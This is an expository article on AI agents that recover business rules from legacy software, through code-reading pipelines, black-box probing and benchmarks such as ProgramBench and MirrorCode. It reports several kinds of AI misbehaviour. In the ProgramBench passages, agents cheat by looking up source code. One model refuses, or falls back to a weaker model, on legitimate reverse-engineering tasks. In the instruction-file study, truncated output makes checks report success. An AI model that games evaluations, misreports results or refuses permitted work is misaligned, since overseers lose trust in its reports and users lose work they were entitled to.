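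A different kind of record can improve the estimate. In Theodoro's main experiment, software replayed recorded agent sessions while two kinds of activity log passed through separate relays. Theodoro shut down both relays together for 15 to 45 seconds, so both logs lost entries from the same period. The interval estimated from the two logs alone contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs. Comparing the logs with the final state of the data raised this to 269. Another 23 runs had technical faults, and counting them all as failures gives 269 out of 300. The typical error was about four actions, in runs of 316 to 353. The experiment used one test system with invented data, and the method would work less well if the logs mostly lost actions that also left no trace in the final data.

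For the utility, the issued bills could serve as the different kind of record. Suppose an agent works backward from a sample of bills and detects 38 business rules, 28 of which are among the 70 already listed. The new estimate is 70 × 38 / 28 = 95 rules. This estimate includes the library's rules, which neither of the first two agents can read, because those rules affect the bills.

That estimate is right only if the rules missing from the first two lists are as likely to show up in the bills as the listed ones. If the library mostly handles rare tariffs, the sample might reveal only four new rules instead of ten, and the estimate would be 70 × 32 / 28 = 80.

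## Recovering rules from code, data and operating records

An estimate that 20 rules are missing is of little use to the utility until someone identifies them. If some of the evidence is readable, an agent can often piece a rule together, because different sources show different parts of it.

For the late fee, the billing program contains the rate and the deadline, the settings table lists M as the exempt class, and the database trigger contains the hardship exemption. An agent that can read all three can write the complete rule and cite a source for each part, then check against issued bills that the system applies it.

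### Reversa's pipeline

De Macedo and da Costa split this work among specialized agents, so that a reviewer can trace a mistake to the step that introduced it. Each agent in Reversa writes files that later ones read:

1. The scout lists the system's languages, dependencies and entry points.
2. The archaeologist analyzes the modules in detail.
3. The detective extracts business rules, permissions and exceptions, including ones the code only implies.
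4. The architect describes how the components and data fit together.
5. The writer turns the findings into a specification for each unit and links the claims to evidence.
6. The reviewer rereads the specifications, goes back to the code to check weak claims, relabels them where necessary and collects questions for the user.

A confirmed claim needs direct evidence in the code or another source that someone can check. An inferred claim rests on weaker signs, such as names or recurring patterns. A gap is something the agents could not safely determine. In the billing system, the 2 percent fee would be confirmed, an agent's guess that class M stands for municipal customers would be inferred, and the contents of the compiled tariff library would be a gap.

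De Macedo and da Costa tested the agents on a COBOL cash machine from an educational project, with five modules in scope and no automated tests. In May 2026, the agents spent four days documenting it and planning a new version in Go. They labeled 490 of their 517 claims confirmed, 24 inferred and 3 gaps. Counting each inferred claim as half, de Macedo and da Costa calculated a confidence index of (490 + 12) / 517, or 97.1 percent. The index measures how sure the agents were, and no outside expert checked how many of the claims were true.

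The 10 registered gaps are a separate list of problems with the whole project. Three were critical, three moderate, two cosmetic and two outside the project's scope. People settled all three critical gaps and two of the moderate ones, and recorded their decisions. This is probably the most useful result, because the agents turned vague uncertainty into questions people could answer.

The agents also wrote 53 test scenarios for comparing the old program with the new one. When de Macedo and da Costa reported their progress, 9 of the 11 rebuilding tasks were complete, but the comparison was still under way. The case therefore shows that the pipeline can produce an organized specification, but not that the specification is correct. De Macedo and da Costa add that rules hidden in databases, or behavior that depends on the live system, may need other tools.

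### Comparing rules with defect records

In *From Code to Requirements*, Agrawal, Das and colleagues (2026) describe a system of seven agents that they built at the IT services company Cognizant and ran on a large organization's Java software. The agents can use source code, tests, configuration files, issue reports, internal documentation, logs and records of calls made by running programs. An engineer first decides which repositories belong to each service, and that choice limits what the inventory can contain.

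The first agent catalogs the files and flags any that seem out of scope. Two more agents then work in parallel. One maps journeys, the routes that users or other systems take through the service. The other collects rules. It first uses conventional software to search the code for conditions, validation checks and threshold values. A language model translates each match into a plain sentence that states who the rule applies to, when, and with what result. Because the model starts from specific lines of code, it is less likely to invent rules, but it will miss any rule that the search patterns do not cover.

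The fourth agent compares the findings with the design of the replacement system, if there is one. The fifth resolves conflicts and finalizes the text, and the last two write acceptance tests and list risks.

Every agent must consult at least two independent sources before it accepts a finding. This helps keep wrong entries out, but hidden rules often appear in only one place. An agent that applied the requirement strictly would drop the hardship trigger, so it would do better to list such a rule with lower confidence.

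When sources conflict, tests outrank documentation. In one example, an unlocked item was always eligible according to a journey, but a rule and a test both showed that the system rejects an item locked to another provider, so the fifth agent corrected the journey. Trusting tests makes sense if they still pass, but a test that nobody has run for years can be as outdated as a manual.

The agents extracted 1,612 rules from 14 services, between 10 and 187 per service. Each service took about nine minutes and about seven cents of model time. Agrawal and colleagues also report a cost saving of more than 98 percent, but that figure is much less certain because they modeled the cost of manual work instead of measuring it, and they give that work as 117 hours per service in one place and 34,981 hours for 18 services in another. They also allow one hour of human review per service, which is about half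 a minute per rule for an average service with 115 rules.

The best part of the evaluation uses records that the agents never saw. When engineers investigate a defect, they often note which business rule the software broke. Agrawal and colleagues had a language model compare the extracted rules with such notes from more than 100 defects in five services. The model matched 115 rules to at least one note, or about a fifth of the services' rules if the services were of average size. If the matches are correct, those 115 rules are very likely real.

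The same defect notes could have served as a second list for a capture-recapture estimate of the missing rules, but Agrawal and colleagues do not report what share of the rules cited in the notes the agents had found. They sent unmatched defects to human reviewers and set aside those that did not concern a rule. Defect notes would also give a skewed sample, since a rule that has worked without trouble for 20 years may never appear in one. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage figures do not establish completeness, and that triggers, stored procedures and calls chosen at run time are underrepresented or out of scope.

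*AgenTest* (2026) extracts business rules from the instructions and tool descriptions of AI agents, then searches directly for rules it missed. A model reads every passage that no rule cites and decides whether the passage contains no rule, supports a rule already on the list or states a new one. A billing agent could do the same with every uncited block of code, but it would only find rules in files it can open.

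### A graph between the old code and the new

A team that translates old code directly into new code cannot easily tell whether a lost rule was never noticed or was noticed and badly implemented, which was a problem in the Visual Basic 6 migration. Ahmed and Galib's AgentModernize adds an inspectable step between the old code and the new. It takes in source code, configuration files, database schemas (descriptions of the tables and their columns) and any documentation. One agent lists the rules, a second arranges them in a Behavioral Specification Graph, a third writes new Python code from the graph, and a fourth tests the code. If tests fail, the third agent tries again, up to three times.

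The graph is defined as

G = (V, E, Pre, Post, Inv)

where V is the set of operations and E the arrows between them. Each arrow has a label that shows whether the next operation always follows, follows under a condition, runs in parallel or handles an error. Pre and Post give the conditions that must hold before and after each operation, and Inv gives those that must always hold. For the operation "add late fee", Pre would require that the payment is more than 30 days overdue and the customer is not on the hardship register. Post would state that the amount due has risen by 2 percent. A reviewer can check these conditions before any new code exists.

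Ahmed and Galib tested the system on eight invented programs, seven from telecommunications and one from banking, each 195 to 310 lines long. They checked its output against a reference list of 106 rules, 42 of which the code only implied. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, the system produced graphs that contained 92.3 percent of the reference rules on average, and 90.2 percent of the rules in the graphs were on the reference list. But the new code passed only 23.0 percent of the tests for those rules.

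The results support Ahmed and Galib's conclusion that writing the code was the bottleneck. Some of the generated code did not run, so its failures can't be used to judge the extraction. On a billing program, the code passed 75.8 percent of its tests without the feedback loop but only 12.1 percent with it, because correcting two rules broke seven others.

With stronger models, one prompt that contained all the old material worked better than the pipeline:

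| Model | Tests passed with the pipeline | Tests passed with one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.0% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 7.8% | 16.0% |

A single prompt leaves no list of rules for anyone to inspect, so an auditor might still prefer the pipeline.

The 92.3 percent figure probably overstates how well the extraction step works. The same person designed the programs and the reference rules, with GPT-4o helping to draft the rules, and real systems are far larger. The reference list may also be incomplete. For one 248-line program, the agents found all 12 reference rules and 13 more that Ahmed and Galib call plausible. The annotator may have left out some of the 13 on purpose because they were trivial, but any others would be real rules that the annotator missed.

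*The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) also tested recovered documents by rebuilding software from them. Models wrote design documents for 29 Python libraries, and an agent rebuilt each library without seeing the original code. Given only a statement of the library's purpose, some tests and a list of required names, the agent passed 33.7 percent of the hidden tests. Adding recovered requirements and architecture documents raised this to 35.8 percent, which was not a significant difference, but the new code was organized more like the original. The models had written the documents from project files and a map of the dependencies between parts, so the documents probably contained few exact rules. Most runs also used up their allowed steps, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

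### Screens, database changes and binaries

Palanisamy and Thiagarajan (2025), in *From Black Box to Blueprint*, describe a harder case from the consultancy Thoughtworks, where part of the source code was gone. The client's system had about 350 screens, more than 650 database tables, 1,200 stored procedures and 45 compiled libraries, each containing thousands of functions. The team wanted a specification detailed enough to build a replacement from.

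The team began with what users could see, using a language model to help describe each field, validation rule and navigation path from the live screens and the web code behind them. They then used change data capture, which records each change to a database, to see what a user's action altered, though they could switch it on only partially. The model combined these records with the stored procedures and each library's list of available functions to suggest which procedures and tables each function probably used. The team checked these suggestions against the data changes they had observed.

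The libraries took several attempts. When the team gave an agent all of a library's functions, it followed references from one to the next until it filled a context window of one million tokens. When the team split the functions into batches of hundreds, many of the descriptions sounded alike and turned out to be invented. Translating one function at a time produced text that the team could neither verify nor connect, and many of the functions were standard library code with no business rules.

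The team succeeded by starting from one business task. They searched a library's stored text for a relevant table name and found the function that used it. They then moved up through the functions that called it, asking the model to describe each in light of what they already knew. This narrowed the search from more than 4,000 functions to about 40.

In one case, a model's users accidentally told it what they hoped to find, and from then on it changed its descriptions to match. They had to start again with a clean context. An auditing agent could do the same if the request mentions a suspected rule, so a second agent that has not been told about the suspicion should check the result.

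The team required at least two independent sources for every conclusion and recorded the source of each piece of information. They completed one slice of the system, from screen to database, and confirmed the specification with administrators and users. They report high confidence but give no error rate or count of rules. The client hired another company for the full project, so nobody knows whether the method would have worked on the rest.

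Database structure is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Specification-Driven Data Architecture Reconstruction*, Grynets, Pochernina and Lyashkevych (2026) asked a language model to suggest missing foreign keys, which link a row in one table to a row in another. Only about 18 percent of its suggestions pointed to an admissible table. An agent should check that the stored values match before it builds a rule on an apparent link, such as one between a column called `class_code` and a table of customer classes.

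### Three chatbots, one inverted rule

A model that reads the code can still infer the wrong rule. In *Semantic Reverse Engineering Legacy Software Applications*, however, Mancas and Mancas (2026) gave short pieces of Visual Basic code to ChatGPT 5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all three correctly inferred that a country's capital must be a city in that country.

They then tried a longer piece of code from a database of royal families. With a few exceptions, the database does not allow two people to rule a country at the same time unless they are married or parent and child. Because a married couple's joint reign is valid only while the database records their marriage, the code stops users from replacing either spouse, unless the two are also parent and child. All three chatbots wrongly reported that the code stops such a couple from being recorded as married.

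The first line of the code skips the check for new records, so it cannot block a new marriage. ChatGPT explained that line correctly but kept its wrong conclusion. When Mancas and Mancas pointed out the error, ChatGPT and Claude corrected it, while Gemini said it understood but repeated the mistake.

The researchers removed the comments and an error message, which they suspect would have revealed the code's meaning. They tested only one longer piece of code, so the result doesn't show how often such errors occur or how long the code must be before they begin. No one appears to have published a retest with newer models, which may well read this code correctly.

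*Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct* (2026) reports a test of two somewhat newer models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. The models received a database's schema, trigger code and rule tables, and had to decide whether each of 100 database states was legal. GPT-5.5, on a high reasoning setting, rejected all 50 legal states, and Kimi K2.6 accepted only two of them. Conventional checks compiled from the same rules made no mistakes. An agent that has recovered a rule should therefore turn it into a program and run it on real records, instead of judging the records by reading them.

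Taking a majority vote among the models would not have helped with the royal marriages, since all three made the same error. In *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization*, Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues (2026) propose scoring COBOL summaries partly by how well different models agree, and they acknowledge that this cannot detect errors shared by all of them. Their published test used summaries from a single model, scored by the model's confidence and how much of the code they covered, so it doesn't measure the value of agreement. Experts accepted 16 of the 17 high-scoring summaries. The text describes 100 pieces of code, but the results table covers only 30.

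### Wrong documentation

Old manuals and comments can help an agent interpret code, but wrong ones can be worse than none. Macke and Doyle (2024), in *Testing the Effect of Code Documentation on Large Language Model Code Understanding*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write tests for 164 short Python functions. To write a test that passes, a model has to predict what the function returns. GPT-4's tests passed 78.5 percent of the time without comments and 68.1 percent of the time with a comment taken from a different function. For GPT-3.5, the rate fell from 44.7 to 22.1 percent. Correct comments made no significant difference.

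Both models are old, and a comment from an unrelated function is a cruder mistake than an outdated manual. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) provides a more realistic test, using instruction files that developers write for coding agents. In one project, the file gave a test command for a folder that had since moved. Agents used the old location in 78 of 80 runs. In 19 of the 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its own work ran no tests because the folder had moved. The failure was easy to miss because agents often shortened the command's output in a way that made the system report success.

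The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run and soon found that the path was wrong because the folder was missing, but none of them corrected the instruction file. An auditing agent may get no such warning when a manual lists last decade's late fee, since copying the wrong number into an inventory causes no error. Mehtiyev and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues in which a written coding standard conflicted with good existing code. Agents made the better choice every time when the standard was right, 33 percent of the time when there was no standard, and never when the standard was wrong.

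Good documentation can still help. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) found that models predicted a function's output 12.8 to 24.5 percent more accurately with documentation that described the code correctly and completely than with documentation written by the developers or generated by another tool. But an agent may not know which documents to trust. *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (2024) proposes having a model write tests from a comment and running them on the code. If the manual gives a late fee of 3 percent but the program charges 2 percent, a test with a payment 31 days overdue would reveal the discrepancy. The agent should then record it, because the manual may describe what the utility meant to charge.

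### Behavior and intent

One objection to this whole approach is that code shows what a system does but not what anyone wanted it to do. *AI Can Rewrite Code But It Cannot Recover Intent*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, points out that a rule in the code may be a valid requirement, an obsolete policy, a workaround for a system that no longer exists or an old defect. For example, the utility's settings table has rounded charges down since 2011. A regulator may have ordered that, or somebody may have changed the setting to get around a printing problem, and the stored value would be the same either way.

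More evidence of the same kind does not solve this. A programmer who misunderstood a policy when writing the code will repeat the mistake in its test. Agrawal and colleagues' rule that tests outrank documentation is therefore better for describing behavior than for recovering requirements. Their defect notes are more informative about intent because engineers use them to state what the software should have done.

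Forrester recommends settling the difference through structured interviews with users, operators and business owners, and recording the answers as confirmed rules. The pipelines already let people make these decisions. Reversa's users resolved five of its gaps. When Agrawal and colleagues' agents cannot resolve a conflict, they give a reviewer the evidence on both sides and a single question to answer.

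Human review works only if somebody still knows the answer. Palanisamy and Thiagarajan found hardly any business knowledge at their client beyond what support staff had picked up, although thousands of people used the system. Forrester expects access to experts to become the main constraint as agents get faster. Half a minute per rule is not enough to find out why a rule exists. To catch rules missing from the list, an interviewer could ask an open question, such as "When does a customer not have to pay a late fee?", before turning to the list.

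The objection matters more for some uses of the inventory than for others. An agent listing what the billing system does needs only to report that it rounds down. An auditor checking compliance compares that behavior with the law, regardless of what the programmer intended. Intent matters most when the utility decides what its new system should do, though even then the reason from 2011 may no longer apply. Somebody at the utility has to make that decision, and an agent can help by separating the behavior it observed from any explanation it guessed.

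Newer software may leave better evidence, because developers who build with a coding agent often say what they want in the conversation. *AfterVibe* (2026) extracts specifications from these conversations and the resulting code changes. For older systems, the closest equivalents are change requests, e-mails and the people who wrote them, if the owners can still find them.

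## Recovering rules by running the system and watching what it does

The utility has no source code for its tariff library, and perhaps no employee who remembers how it works. It can still call the library with any usage figure and band code and record the charge returned. An agent with black-box access like this has to choose inputs that reveal the rules and judge when it has tried enough. It also needs a test copy, because thousands of trial calls to the live system could produce real bills.

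### Learning a small machine with L*

Many programs respond differently to the same input depending on earlier inputs. Suppose the utility has another compiled program, which flags accounts for disconnection. Each month it receives m for a missed payment or p for a payment, and then shows whether the account is flagged. Two missed payments in a row set the flag and the next payment clears it, but the agent does not know this.

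A program like this is a finite-state machine. It has a fixed set of internal states, and each input either moves it to another state or leaves it in the same one. The flagging program needs three states, for zero, one, and two or more missed payments in a row.

In 1987, Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that can learn any machine of this kind from two types of query. In a membership query, the agent resets the program, feeds it a sequence of inputs and notes whether the account ends up with a flag. In an equivalence query, the agent proposes a complete machine. It then either learns that the proposal is right or receives a counterexample, a sequence of inputs for which the proposed machine and the real one give different results.

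L* keeps the answers in a table. Each row is a sequence of inputs so far, and each column is something to try next. For the flagging program, it goes like this:

1. The agent tries the empty sequence, m and p. None of them produces a flag, so its first hypothesis is a machine with one state that never flags anybody.
2. An equivalence query returns the counterexample mm, which does produce a flag. The agent adds rows for m and mm, and for each of these followed by one more input.
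3. The table now contradicts itself. Neither the empty sequence nor m produces a flag, so they appear to lead to the same state. But one more missed payment produces a flag after m and no flag after the empty sequence. The agent adds a column for "one more m" to tell them apart.
4. The agent fills in the new column and finds three different patterns, which become the three states of its second hypothesis.

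| Inputs so far | Flag now | Flag after one more m | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | A |
| m | No | Yes | B |
| mm | Yes | Yes | C |
| p | No | No | A |
| mp | No | No | A |
| mmp | No | No | A |
| mmm | Yes | Yes | C |

The agent reads the arrows between states from the table. A missed payment leads from A to B, from B to C and from C back to C, and a payment always leads to A. This machine is correct, so a second equivalence query confirms it. The agent has used 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries. It still has to work out that state B means "one missed payment".

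Angluin proved that learning a machine with n states takes at most n equivalence queries, because each counterexample reveals at least one new state. The number of membership queries grows polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

In practice, nobody can answer an equivalence query about a real black box, so the agent has to run many test sequences through both the program and its hypothesis instead. A mismatch serves as a counterexample, but matches don't prove that the two are equivalent. Suppose the program also clears the flag after 12 missed payments in a row, because the account then goes to a debt collector. If the agent tests its three-state machine on 1,000 random sequences of 12 inputs, the chance that any of them consists entirely of missed payments is only about 22 percent.

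In *Refactoring of Legacy Software using Model Learning and Equivalence Checking* (2016), Schuts, Hooman and Vaandrager compared an old control component at Philips, which makes medical equipment, with a new implementation meant to replace it. They learned a model of each and looked for differences using a model checker, a program that can compare two such models exhaustively. By gradually enlarging the set of inputs, they arrived at versions of a power control service whose learned behavior was equivalent.

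An exact comparison of this kind is a good way to find a rule that a rewrite has dropped, and it needs no source code. But it covers only the behavior found in the learning step. If the tests were too short to trigger a rare behavior in the old component, the model of that component will not include it, and the comparison will not show whether the rewrite dropped it.

L* also suits control software better than billing software. A control component typically accepts a small set of commands, while the tariff library accepts thousands of usage figures, and L* would treat each one as a separate input. The agent could group the figures, for instance into those below and above 500 kilowatt-hours, but it would already have to know where the price changes to choose sensible groups.

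### Searching for thresholds

*BlackBoxToBlueprint* (Rathore, 2025) tries to automatically find the boundaries where a small change in a system's input changes its output. Its agent is a small neural network that learns by trial and error, not a language model. The agent changes the input slightly at each step and earns a reward whenever the output changes, so it learns to move back and forth across boundaries. Conventional software then sorts the inputs recorded just before each change into four clusters and fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, to tell the clusters apart.

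Rathore demonstrated the method on three dummy systems, each a simple Python function with known rules.

| Dummy system | True boundaries | Output changes recorded | Boundaries in the recovered rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input, two categories | 5 | 75 | 4.89, 4.92 and 4.96 |
| Two inputs, three levels | 0 for both inputs | 200 | −1.29 and 1.18 for the first input, −1.37 for the second |
| One input, a middle range | −2 and 2 | 65 | −2.08, 0.00 and 2.06 |

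The results for the first and third systems are close, but in the second the recovered boundaries are off by more than 1 on a scale from −5 to 5. Part of the problem is that the tree predicts an input's cluster instead of what the system will do with it. Because there are always four clusters, a system with one threshold gets three dividing lines, and the third system gets a line at zero, where nothing changes. The rules also end in labels such as "Cluster_3", so someone must still look up what the system does on each side of a boundary.

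Bisection can find a single threshold with far fewer tests. In the first system, the inputs −10 and 10 give different categories, so a boundary lies between them. The agent tests the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends give different categories, and repeats. Eleven tests narrow the boundary's location to an interval of less than 0.01, compared with the 20,000 steps that Rathore's agent took in training alone.

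Bisection must start from two inputs with different outputs, but the third system gives the same output at both ends of its range. An exploring agent could help find suitable starting points in a system with many inputs. On this system, though, two in five random guesses would land in the middle range, and Rathore did not compare the trained agent with random search.

The tariff library poses a further problem, because almost any change in usage changes the charge. Rathore leaves numerical outputs to future work. A billing agent could look instead at how much each extra kilowatt-hour adds to the charge. If every kilowatt-hour up to 500 adds 14.2 cents and the next one adds 17, a price band ends at 500. The agent would have to repeat this for every band code it knows, and it would learn nothing about codes it didn't try.

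### Rebuilding whole programs in ProgramBench

An agent built on a language model can read the manual, design its own experiments and write down what it learns as code. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested the limits of this ability by asking agents to rebuild entire programs from their behavior.

The benchmark, built mostly by researchers at Meta, consists of 200 open-source programs. They range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg, with a median of 8,635 lines of code. For each task, the agent received a compiled program and its usage documentation. It could run the program but not read the file, which ruled out decompiling, and it had no internet access. It had up to 1,000 steps and six hours to write a new program, in any language, that behaved the same way.

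A task counted as solved only if the new program passed every hidden test. Another agent had written these tests with access to the source code, adding more to cover as many lines as possible. There were 248,853 tests in total, with a median of 770 per program. On a sample of 100 programs, they ran 79.7 percent of the lines on average, so a program could pass every test and still have some behavior unchecked.

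At launch in May 2026, none of the nine models solved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95 percent of the tests on 3 percent of the programs. Its average pass rate was 51.2 percent overall, 73.8 percent on the easy programs and 25.0 percent on the hard ones. These averages somewhat overstate its ability because every test set includes very simple tests, such as whether the program prints its help text.

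The agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1 percent of runs, mostly long before the time limit. They could have kept comparing their version with the original until then, but they could not see what they had missed. An auditing agent that has to list every rule has the same problem. GPT 5.4 issued a median of 17 commands per program, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued 868. Among the four models that Yang and colleagues examined most closely, 23 to 34 percent of actions involved running or inspecting the original.

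Longer runs scored only slightly better overall, so more steps alone would not have been enough. More reasoning, however, seems to have helped at least one model. By 11 May, the leaderboard on the *ProgramBench* website (2026) showed GPT 5.5 passing at least 95 percent of the tests on 1.5 percent of programs at its default setting, 5 percent at "high" and 13.5 percent at "xhigh". It also solved one task completely, or 0.5 percent of the total, at each of the two higher settings. Kilian Lieret, one of the benchmark's creators, announced the result in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (2026). One solution was in C and the other in Python, so the agent had not simply reproduced one remembered program.

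Those scores predate the GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5, so they are a lower bound on what agents can do now. Scores for some newer models also need careful interpretation. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused some test prompts or passed them to the less capable Opus 4.8, and includes a chart showing a fallback rate of 100 percent on ProgramBench. The benchmark's instructions describe the task as reverse engineering, which may have triggered the safeguards. A utility with a legitimate reason to probe its own library could encounter the same refusals or fallbacks.

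A rebuilt program is useful to an auditor because an agent can read its code and list the rules, but it may omit parts of the original. Among solutions that passed at least 75 percent of the tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the programs they copied. Some of the difference is probably just more compact code, but some of the missing lines may have handled cases that the agent never tried.

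Yang and colleagues allowed internet access in a separate experiment. For three of the four models, a panel of AI judges flagged cheating on 20 to 36 percent of the tasks, mostly for looking up the source code. In an audit, finding the source code would be a success, but the agent would still have to check that it matches the version the utility runs. Black-box tests are a good way to do that.

### MirrorCode and the value of examples

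Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* (2026) sets a similar task, and agents have had more success with it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, developed it with METR, which evaluates AI models. Its 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters and bioinformatics tools. As in ProgramBench, the agent can run the original but not read it, and the new program must match its output exactly. Agents have rebuilt several of the programs but have not fully solved the benchmark.

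Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The run took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI believes the same work would take an unaided engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only one on a rarely used command for editing dates. Gotree therefore remains unsolved under the strict rule, which requires passing every test. An auditor might apply the same standard, because an audit that missed a rule affecting one bill in 2,000 would be incomplete.

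| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 |
| Tests the agent can see | None | About two thirds, on average |
| Language of the new program | The agent chooses | The benchmark specifies |
| Limit per attempt | 1,000 steps and 6 hours | 10 billion tokens and 7 days on the current leaderboard |
| Programs successfully rebuilt | None at launch, one by 11 May 2026 | Several |

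The most obvious difference is MirrorCode's larger budget, which allowed one run to last 19 days and cost $2,600. But agents rarely reached the limits in ProgramBench, so the budget is probably not the main reason they did better on MirrorCode. The choice of programs also matters. According to Yang and colleagues, MirrorCode's developers vetted an early set of programs by hand to check that a human engineer could feasibly rebuild them, while ProgramBench accepted almost any project that produces a working program without internet access.

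The visible tests are likely to matter most. They give the agent examples of which features and input formats count, whereas an agent in ProgramBench has to think of every relevant case itself. A scoring tool also lets the agent check its work against the visible tests as often as it likes. The other tests, about 34 percent, stay hidden so that the agent cannot pass by storing a table of answers. For the tariff library, past calls could serve as the visible tests. If the utility recorded the usage figure, band code and resulting charge for each call, the agent would know which codes customers have, and it could hold back a third of the records to check its rules.

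Epoch AI warns against comparing scores from MirrorCode's current leaderboard with those in the original paper. The leaderboard leaves out the small programs and runs the other 15 in two languages each, three times per task. The paper covered all 25 programs, mostly with a tenth of the leaderboard's token budget.

Both benchmarks probably overstate how well agents would do on a private legacy system, because models are likely to have seen the open-source originals in training. Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt several programs with no sign of memorization and failed on others that showed signs of it, which suggests that memorization is not the main factor. When Yang and colleagues made agents use a different programming language from the original, scores fell noticeably for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but rose by 4.2 percent for the three GPT models. Neither check shows how well an agent would do on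 a tariff library whose conventions appear nowhere else.

### What no amount of testing can settle

An agent can run only a finite number of tests, so the longest has some finite length L. Another system could behave exactly like the system being tested for the first L inputs and differently after that. Both would produce the same results on every test, so the agent cannot tell from the tests which of the two it is testing.

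In theory, a limit on the number of internal states removes this problem. Vasilevskii (1973) and Chow (1978) devised test sets that are complete under such a limit. If the real machine has at most k more states than the hypothesis, the agent goes to each known state, tries every sequence of k + 1 inputs from there, and checks which state it reaches. With two possible inputs, that makes 2^(k+1) sequences per known state.

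The version of the flagging program that sends accounts to a debt collector after 12 missed payments has 13 states, ten more than the agent's hypothesis. If the agent allowed for ten extra states, it would need 2^11 = 2,048 sequences from each of its three states, about 6,000 in total, and would be certain to find the rule. If it allowed for 30 extra states, it would need more than six billion sequences. There is no useful limit on the number of states in a real program, because one kilobyte of memory can hold 2^8,192 different patterns, and the tariff library surely uses more than a kilobyte.

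A rule can also be impractical to find by testing even if a single input triggers it. Suppose bills carry a free-text reference code, and a programmer made one string of eight lowercase letters cancel the whole charge. There are 26^8, or about 209 billion, such strings. At 1,000 tries a second, a full search would take more than six and a half years. A thousand copies of the system could finish it in two and a half days, but a ten-letter string would take them about four and a half years.

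Wrong guesses would not help the agent find the right string, because they all produce the same normal bill. Bisection and Rathore's method work only when the agent can reach the boundary by moving toward it or by chance, and here the exception is a single string. The formulas for estimating unseen behavior would also miss the problem, since after a million ordinary results they would estimate that almost nothing is left to find. The agent would do better to look at past bills, because if anyone has used the string, those bills will include a customer with normal usage and a charge of zero.

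Some rules depend on things the agent does not think of as inputs. The library might read the computer's clock and apply a different rounding rule starting on 1 January, or look up a holiday calendar in a file. Tests run in May would then give consistent results that are wrong for January. An agent that controls the test machine can easily change the date and repeat a sample of its calls, but it must first suspect that the date affects the results.

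### Does ProgramBench test for behavior that nobody could discover?

This limit became a practical dispute soon after ProgramBench appeared. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the hidden tests check behavior that an agent could not reasonably find. Its extreme case is a program with a backdoor, which behaves normally until it receives one particular string. Its real example is seqtk, a tool for analyzing biological sequences. According to the post, the tests cover two seqtk subcommands, including `kfreq`, that the documentation given to the agent does not mention.

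Yang and colleagues had considered the objection in the original paper. They audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used a flag or subcommand missing from the program's documentation. They also found five programs whose output could plausibly depend on incidental details of the code, such as the last digit of a calculation, but none of the tests for those programs checked such details. They argue more broadly that the agent can run the original program with any input, so it can in principle observe everything the tests check.

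The post quotes that paper, so the audit was an earlier defense and doesn't address the seqtk example. If the post is right about seqtk, the audit missed at least one case. That could decide whether one task is solved, because a single failed test leaves it unsolved. But it can hardly explain the overall results at launch, when the best models were failing about half of all the tests.

The audit also doesn't show whether a manual describes the conditions that change a flag's behavior. A manual can list every flag and still not mention that one of them behaves differently when a file is empty or a number is negative. The agent that wrote the tests could see such conditions in the source code and was trying to reach every line. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some tests may therefore target obscure cases, but they regard finding them as part of the challenge. That is a fair test of thoroughness,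 but a low score is hard to interpret because the researchers didn't measure how well people do. They estimate that an average task could take a person or a team days, weeks or even months.

A commenter on the post also raised the concern that the original program itself failed about 10 percent of the tests in one set. Those tests should not affect the scores, because the benchmark marks them as ignored, and Yang and colleagues say they discard any test that the original does not pass consistently. Vetto has tried to improve the design with *ProgramBench Vetted*, which offers 50 tasks on the same principle and adds checks for fairness, duplicate tests and ways to cheat.

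The seqtk example is also much less extreme than a backdoor. There are about 12 million possible five-letter names, so an agent trying 1,000 a second would reach `kfreq` in under three and a half hours, within the six-hour limit. This would work only if the program responded differently to valid names. The agent would also need some reason to suspect an unlisted command, and would then have to work out what it does.

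## Recovering rules from compiled programs, including deliberately concealed ones

An agent that can only run the tariff library could spend years guessing an eight-letter code that cancels a charge. If it can also read the binary, it might find the code in minutes, because the file must contain the instructions that check each reference code. But those instructions are written for a processor, and compilation has removed most of what would help a reader understand them.

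### What compilation removes

If the utility's late-fee program were in C, its source code might look like this:

```
/* 2% after 30 days, tariff board decision of 2009 */
if (bill->days_overdue > 30)
    bill->amount_due *= 1.02;
```

From the compiled version, a decompiler might produce this:

```
if (0x1e < *(int *)(param_1 + 0x18))
    *(double *)(param_1 + 0x20) =
        *(double *)(param_1 + 0x20) * DAT_00104010;
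```

The comment explaining the reason for the fee is gone, and so are the names. The number of days overdue is now a value stored 24 bytes (0x18 in hexadecimal) into an unnamed record, and the 30-day limit appears as 0x1e. The 2 percent is in a separate block of constants at address 00104010.

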